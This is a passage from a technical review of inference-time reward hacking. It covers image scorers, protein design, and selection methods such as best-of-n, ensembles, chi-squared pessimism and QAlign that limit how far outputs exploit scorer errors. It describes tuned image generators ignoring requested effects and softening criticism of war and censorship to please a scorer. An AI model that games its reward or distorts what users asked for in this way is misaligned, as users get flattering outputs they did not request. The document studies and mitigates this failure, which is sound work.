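| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

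On prompts for an angry face, HPSv3 scored a happy face higher 81% of the time. In one example, the happy face scored 14.6 and the angry one 11.4. At β = 1, that 3.2-point lead would multiply the odds of the happy face by about 25. HPSv3 also gave Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.2, compared with roughly 10 to 15 for AI-generated clip art.

Generators tuned to score well on such models can return attractive images even when the prompt asks for something else. Guo and colleagues compared DanceFlux, a version of the Flux image model tuned for attractive results, with Google's Nano Banana. On eight prompts shown in the paper, which asked for effects such as heavy blur or distortion, DanceFlux returned bright, polished pictures, and a language model used as a judge found none of the requested effects in them. DanceFlux also softened the criticism in prompts about war, pollution and censorship,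 while Flux Krea, a less heavily tuned relative, kept it. HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux version higher in all 20 pairs tested.

Selection would not have avoided this. Suppose a generator asked for an angry face produces one 80% of the time and a happy one otherwise, and HPSv3's scores for both follow normal distributions with equal spread. Best-of-16 then returns a happy face about 64% of the time. Happy faces, like padded summaries, are too common in the base model for the n-fold limit to help. The sampling side predicted this failure in 2022, where the user gets a realistic picture of something they did not want, and here it happens without extreme search.

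Guo and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of training, since the generators differ in other ways. Their prompts also deliberately target the scorers' weakness, and someone who asks for an attractive holiday picture might be happy with DanceFlux. The evidence of a fault in the scorer is stronger, because the emotion test changes little except the expression on a face.

### Designed proteins

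Proteins allow a stricter test, because a laboratory can check whether a design works. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to function. Programs such as AlphaFold2 predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and estimate how reliable the prediction is. Designers can use that estimate as a score.

One method, called *hallucination*, searches for a high score directly. It starts with a random sequence, changes a few amino acids at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that make the predictor more confident. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, made 129 proteins this way using an earlier predictor, and 27 of them were well behaved in solution and had the expected kind of structure.

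The same approach did much worse with AlphaFold2. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* that most proteins designed this way were insoluble when bacteria produced them, despite good scores. They then kept the predicted shapes and used ProteinMPNN to replace the sequences. This model, trained on the sequences and structures of known proteins, takes a shape and samples sequences likely to fold into it.

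| | Searched sequences | ProteinMPNN sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Median soluble protein per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Soluble designs | few | 73 of 96 |
| Designs that assembled as intended | – | 50 of 96 |

The third measure comes from a test of size, which shows whether the right number of chains have joined together but not whether every part has the right shape. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, gives more direct evidence of shape. It reports crystal structures for seven designs, with a median deviation from the intended shape of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

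The successful designs used search to find shapes, many of which differed considerably from any known protein, and sampling to supply sequences for them. They therefore don't show that sampling beat search outright. The search seems to have exploited the predictor mainly in the choice of amino acids. AlphaFold2 was trained on natural proteins that had folded well enough for their structures to be determined, so its training did little to teach it which sequences would clump together. ProteinMPNN was trained on similar proteins, but its samples imitate their sequences and so tend to be soluble too, even though nobody scored them for solubility.

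This also partly answers the objection that staying close to normal outputs rules out anything new. The designs had unfamiliar shapes but fairly natural sequences, so restricting one feature of an output to what is typical can leave another free to change.

Later work has used both methods successfully. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, generated shapes with a diffusion model, sampled sequences with ProteinMPNN and filtered them with AlphaFold2. Of their designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target, 19% worked. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, returned to following AlphaFold2's gradient and reported success rates from 10% to 100% depending on the target, with an average of 46%. Because the targets differed between the two papers, the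 averages do not show that following the gradient is better, only that it can work.

BindCraft takes precautions that the early searches lacked. After the search, it keeps the part of the sequence that touches the target and redesigns the rest with a version of ProteinMPNN. It then filters the results with a different version of AlphaFold2 from the one used in the search, so a design cannot pass just by exploiting the faults of one network.

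### What carries over to text

Checking outputs with a second scorer carries over most directly to language models. An answer is suspect if it scores well only with the reward model used to train the language model, just as a protein is suspect if it scores well with only one predictor. The second scorer must have different faults from the first, though, and two versions of AlphaFold2 may well share some.

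ProteinMPNN's advantage is harder to reproduce. Nearly every protein in its training data had actually folded, so there is good evidence that sequences typical of that data work. We can't similarly infer that a sentence is true because it is typical, so staying close to the base distribution protects against insoluble proteins much better than against false statements.

Seeking the most probable output also causes fewer problems for proteins than for text. The chosen shape fixes the length of the sequence, so the most probable output cannot be empty. Designers usually run ProteinMPNN at settings that strongly favour the most probable amino acids. Similar settings would risk repetition in an open-ended essay.

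Protein design differs most from text generation in its final check. A laboratory can discard the 23 of 96 designs that are insoluble and keep the others, so a design method can be useful even if it often fails. Computer programs with thorough tests and mathematical proofs that a machine can check allow a similar kind of filtering. For advice, summaries and most other writing, the final judge is a person, who may share the scorer's biases.

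## Selection rules that limit the effect of scorer errors

Without a laboratory test to remove bad outputs at the end, developers have to guard against scorer errors by changing how they use the score. They can stop at a moderate number of samples, choose among them less greedily, adjust each candidate's score before comparing candidates, or sample from a different target distribution.

### Stopping near the peak

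*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the *hacking threshold* as the setting (n, for best-of-n) beyond which average true quality falls while the score and the KL divergence keep rising.

Raising n can start to reduce quality even when n is small. Suppose an output's true quality equals its position in the scorer's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1), which is 0.49 for one sample, 0.81 for ten and 0.36 for 100. If a small fraction a at the top is worthless, the best n is about 1/√a, so it is about 100 when the top one in 10,000 outputs is worthless.

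The paper's method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs that have both a score and a reliable quality rating, for example from a judge too expensive to use on every request. It converts the scores to ranks u between 0 and 1, then looks for the n that satisfies

∫ q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where q(u) is the true quality at rank u. The left side is proportional to the rate at which average quality changes with n, so it is zero at a peak. Developers need the ratings only once, but they need many of them, because a sample of 100 rated outputs contains on average only one from the top 1%, where the damage occurs.

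The method relies on a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose outputs in the top 0.1% of the ranking are good, the rest of the top 10% are bad, the next 50% are good and the bottom 40% are bad. Average quality then rises, falls and rises again as n grows.

| n | Chance of a good output |
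|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 45 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Quality changes direction twice here. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if quality rises and then falls only once along the ranking, which is a reasonable guess for many scorers but not certain. If that assumption fails, HedgeTune could select the wrong turning point.

### Choosing less greedily among the samples

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and returns one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from an objective much like the one in KL-penalised training. The rule maximises the expected score plus β times the entropy of the choice, among all ways of choosing at random from the n candidates. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero and plain sampling as β grows.

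If the scores are ranks between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−1/β)) ).

With β = 0.2, this limit is 4.1 nats for 100 samples and 5.0 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 1/β, or 5 nats. The same expression without the logarithm limits the factor by which any single output's probability can increase. At β = 0.2, that factor is at most about 148 however many samples the developer draws, whereas under ordinary best-of-n the limit grows with n.

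Converting the scores to ranks matters because a single very high score can dominate soft selection on raw scores. In the four-output example, D has a raw score of 10 and may be nonsense, while C, the best honest summary, scores 2. At β = 2.7, soft best-of-4 on the raw scores returns D about 90% of the time when D is among the samples, but it is only about twice as likely to pick C as A when both are among them. Soft selection on raw scores therefore loses much of the benefit of selecting C and hardly reduces the risk from D.

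Aminian and colleagues bound how far soft selection with a flawed scorer can depart from soft selection by true quality. The bound depends on a measure of the scorer's error, β · ln E[exp(error²/β)], where the average is over the base model's outputs and β is the temperature, with higher values making selection softer. At large β the measure is close to the mean squared error, and at small β it approaches the square of the largest error. Suppose the scorer is right except for one output in a million, where the error is 1. The measure is then 0.00003 at β = 0.2 and 0.31 at β = 0.05. A rare mistake that hardly affects the bound at one temperature can therefore dominate it at a lower one.

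*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests soft best-of-n on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The experimenters made the score accurate for most answers, but made true quality fall as the score rose among the highest-ranked ones. When this affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at its best temperature selected answers with about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n did with about 50 or more samples.

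A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. With a well-chosen temperature, soft best-of-n reached the peak quality without the later decline. The best setting was plain sampling where the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout. Softness seems to help here mainly by reducing the harm from a large n, rather than by making the best result much better. Finding the right temperature still requires some measure of true quality.

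### Penalising unusual candidates

Regularised best-of-n, which Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024, draws n samples as usual but adds a term for closeness to the base model before picking the winner. In one version the term is the log-probability, so the rule returns the sample with the highest

r(x) + λ · log p(x).

This is the objective of single-output search, but restricting it to sampled candidates makes it much safer. For example, an empty answer might have a base probability of 1 in 1,000, while a good 100-token answer scores 10 points more but has a log-probability of −150. At λ = 0.1, an exact search always chooses the empty answer over the good one. Regularised best-of-100 can return the empty answer only when it is among the samples, which happens 9.5% of the time.

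The safety comes from the limited number of samples, not from the penalty. With 1,000 samples, the rule selects the empty answer 63% of the time, and as n grows without limit it becomes the exact search. The penalty can also remove the benefit of selection. In the four-output example, regularised best-of-4 at λ = 5 returns A, the dull summary, 94% of the time.

Another version measures closeness by meaning. It represents each candidate as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and penalises the candidate's average distance from the other samples. This avoids the preference for empty text, because an empty answer is unlike most of the others. Yu and colleagues object that the computation grows with the square of n. There are about 131,000 pairs to compare among 512 candidates, and about 78 million among 12,500.

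Both versions penalise rarity, so neither helps much against padding. A direct correction for padding may work better. Ichihara and colleagues studied several forms of regularised best-of-n and found that a simple length term did better in their experiments than the earlier penalties.

### Penalising doubtful scores

A developer can penalise answers whose scores look unreliable, rather than all unusual answers. Coste and colleagues did this with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. One of their rules uses the lowest score any member gives an answer, and another uses the average score minus a constant times the variance of the members' scores.

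Suppose four of five reward models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 10. The average is 2.8, which would beat a good answer that all five score at 2. Taking the minimum gives the bad answer 1, and subtracting a tenth of the variance from the average gives it 1.5, so either rule chooses the good answer. If all five models give the bad answer 10, neither rule helps.

Coste and colleagues reported that these rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing quality. These results do not count errors that the ensemble shared with the larger reward model used as the standard. The ensemble's members are also likely to share some errors with each other, such as overrating long outputs, because they were trained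 on the same data.

Yu and colleagues get a similar signal from a single reward model, with a method they call *caution*. They train a second, smaller network to predict the values at one of the reward model's internal layers, using ordinary answers written by the base model. At selection time, a large prediction error suggests that the answer is unlike those the network was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the score. This adds roughly as much computation as scoring each answer a second time.

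They trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. The table gives accuracy after selection from 512 answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy across values of n from 79.3% to 82.6% and reduced the drop after that peak from 7.7 points to 1.5. Most of the improvement came from the familiarity signal. Used alone, it nearly matched its combination with the reward model's score on GSM8K and outperformed the combination on the two harder sets, so ignoring a reward model's score works better than adding a penalty to it when the model is actively misleading.

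The signal depends on what the network is trained to predict. When the target was the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's internal features, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. Predictors that copied the features more accurately also did worse, probably because they had learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers too.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. Caution moved the wrong answer about three people's laundry from first to 996th out of 1,000, and Yu and colleagues think the answer looked unfamiliar because it lacked the expected format. If that explains many of the corrections, a simple format check would give some of the same improvement. The experiments also don't show how caution would rank an excellent answer in an unusual style, or a fluent answer in a familiar style that exploits the scorer's errors.

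### Chi-squared pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025) study what any selection rule can guarantee when we know only the scorer's mean squared error, ε², on the base model's outputs. They assume that scores and true quality lie between zero and a known maximum. For best-of-n, the possible loss from scorer errors grows in proportion to ε√n.

For example, suppose that one output in n is overrated by ε√n and the scorer is right about the rest. The mean squared error is then (ε√n)²/n, or ε², as assumed. If the overrated outputs rank first, best-of-n returns one of them 63% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, the overrating could be 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.5 for n = 2,500.

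This is a worst-case result. For every large n, some scorer with the given average error does this much damage, but it can be a different scorer for each n. A developer who knows only the average error therefore can't rule out that a particular scorer will give worse results as n grows, though the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

A small n limits the effect of scorer errors but makes good outputs harder to find. Huang and colleagues show that even at the best n, best-of-n can have a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error, while the best possible rule has a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, those terms are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and the rarity of good outputs.

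Their replacement penalises *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the average of (π(x)/p(x) − 1)² over the base model's outputs. Squaring the ratio makes large increases in probability much more expensive than under KL divergence. The exact optimum is

π(x) = p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − t)/β),

where t is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight therefore grows in a straight line with its score, not exponentially as in the tilted distribution, and outputs that score below t never appear.

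The table applies the formula to the four-output example. The last column assumes that D is nonsense with a true quality of zero and that the other scores are right.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 36% | 32% | 28% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 11% | 37% | 42% | 10% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 26% | 55% | 19% | 1.36 |
| 0.28 | 0% | 0% | 68% | 32% | 1.36 |

The chi-squared rule's highest average quality at any β is about 1.36, compared with 0.77 for the tilted distribution at its best β and 1.70 for best-of-n at its best n. It does worse than best-of-n here because it still responds to the size of D's score, while best-of-n uses only ranks. If D scored 100 instead of 10, D would get 98% of the probability at β = 1, so the assumption of a known maximum score matters and the rule can't replace clipping.

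To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws n outputs and uses their scores to estimate t. It then goes through the outputs in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw without selection. Extra samples make acceptance more likely without making the selection stricter. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the algorithm needs on the order of 10 samples, times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the tilted distribution by the same method could need on the order of exp(10), or about 22,000.

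With a well-chosen β, the rule's loss is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can guarantee, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Quality can still fall with n if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on the scorer's error and on how well the base model covers good outputs, which the developer doesn't normally know. According to Huang and colleagues, in some cases no β gives the tilted distribution this guarantee.

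The experiment compared the rule with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model. Each figure is uncertain by about one percentage point.

| Reward model | Chi-squared rule | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
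| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

The rule clearly helped with the weakest reward model, mostly by avoiding harm, and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the rule, because the researchers chose the best β but kept n fixed at a very large value. On other mathematics and science questions, many differences were within the margin of error.

Yu and colleagues criticise the rule as too conservative because it penalises every large increase in probability, even when the scorer is unlikely to be wrong about the output. Caution is meant to distinguish outputs the scorer is likely to misjudge from the rest, but its only theoretical guarantee is for a simplified linear model.

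### Sampling the tilted distribution without training

Another approach is to sample directly from the exact tilted distribution, which avoids some failures of real training. QAlign, a method published in 2025, does this with a random walk. It starts with an ordinary output, picks a random point in the text, and has the base model rewrite everything after that point. If the new text scores higher, the walk normally moves to it. If the new text scores lower by an amount d, the walk moves to it with probability exp(−d/β) and otherwise stays put. A small correction accounts for differences in length. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each output equals that output's probability under the tilted distribution.

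The walk differs from a search because it sometimes moves to worse outputs. A search keeps only the best text it has found, while the walk visits many good summaries in turn, so their probabilities add up. A developer who returned only the text with the highest penalised score from the walk would lose this advantage.

Suppose that each step of the walk in the four-output example proposes a completely new summary from the base model. At β = 2.7, the walk moves to the outlier, D, whenever the base model proposes it, which happens once in 100 steps on average. It then has about a 3.3% chance of leaving at each step, so it stays for about 30 steps on average. The walk spends 23% of its time at D, which matches the formula for the tilted distribution. At β = 1, it would stay at D for about 8,100 steps on average.

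Like the tilted distribution, the walk is thus sensitive to one inflated score, but a short walk is partly protected because it can't move to D until the base model proposes D. After 100 steps at β = 1, the walk has reached D about 63% of the time and has usually stayed there, so D is about as likely as under best-of-100. This protection is weaker when the walk rewrites only the end of a text, because an unusual opening that the walk keeps can make a later unusual ending much more likely.

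*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* changes the target itself by giving the base model and the scorer separate weights. In the simplest form, the new target is proportional to

p(x)^a · exp(r(x)/β).

With a = 1 this is the tilted distribution. A larger a favours outputs with high probability under the base model. With a = 2 and β = 2.7, D's share in the four-output example falls from 23% to 0.9%, which makes the result safer, but A's rises from 29% to 54%, which makes it duller. If D is nonsense, average true quality is 0.61, slightly below the 0.68 of plain sampling.

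For long texts, a large a also brings back the problems of the most probable output. If a grows and β shrinks so that a × β stays fixed, the target concentrates on the single output that a penalised search would return. The extra weight therefore lets developers choose any point between sampling and search, but they still need to know which point gives the highest true quality.

### Whether best-of-n is optimal

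Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, concludes that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when n is well chosen. The theorems do not contradict each other because they use different measures of success and different assumptions about the scorer.

The first paper measures average true quality, and the second measures the true win rate, which is the chance of beating an output sampled from the base model. Suppose ordinary outputs have quality spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and one output in 1,000 has a quality of 1. A procedure that always returns an ordinary output from just below the top 1% has a quality of about 0.1 and a win rate of about 99%. One that always finds the exceptional output has a quality of 1 and a win rate of 99.95%. The second procedure's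 average quality is ten times as high, but its win rate is less than one percentage point higher. The cases that make best-of-n look suboptimal in the first paper rely on rare outputs of this kind, which can greatly raise or lower average quality while hardly changing the win rate.

Sriraman and Block also measure scorer error differently, using the share of pairs of base-model outputs that the scorer puts in the wrong order. A scorer that doubles every true value has no error on this measure, because it ranks everything correctly, but it can have a large squared error. Conversely, if many outputs are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors can put half of those pairs in the wrong order with almost no squared error. Sriraman and Block argue that pairwise error fits reward models better because developers train them on comparisons. They also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee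 a small loss in average quality.

In their analysis, the possible loss from scorer errors grows roughly in proportion to n times the pairwise error. If the scorer misorders one pair in 1,000, the guarantee is useful for n = 10 but almost uninformative for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can therefore be optimal at the right n and still overoptimise at larger n, as both papers conclude.

Sriraman and Block suggest drawing n samples and returning a random one from the top fraction 1/M, so that the possible loss from scorer errors depends on M instead of n. This is in effect a quantiliser, and extra samples only make its cut-off more precise. The trade-off is a lower win rate according to the scorer, which with M = 10 approaches 95% as n grows, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000. Sriraman and Block also prove that on some problems the chi-squared rule has a far lower win rate than this one, whatever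 its β.

In the four-output example with a nonsensical D, keeping the top fifth of the base distribution returns C 95% of the time and D 5%, for an average true quality of 1.90. Best-of-n, the chi-squared rule and the tilted distribution cannot reach that average at any setting. But the result depends on D being nonsense and on the choice of a fifth, which happens to include all of C and none of B. If D's true quality matched its score of 10, rules that respond to the size of scores could do much better.

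Win rate is a poor measure when the worst outputs do serious harm, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. Average quality distinguishes them, but only if the quality ratings reflect the size of the harm. Experiments on mathematics problems can't settle the choice, because the two measures nearly coincide when every answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues expect a well-tuned best-of-n to be close to optimal in that case. Sriraman and Block add that, in the earlier paper's experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the chi-squared rule in accuracy or the number of samples needed.
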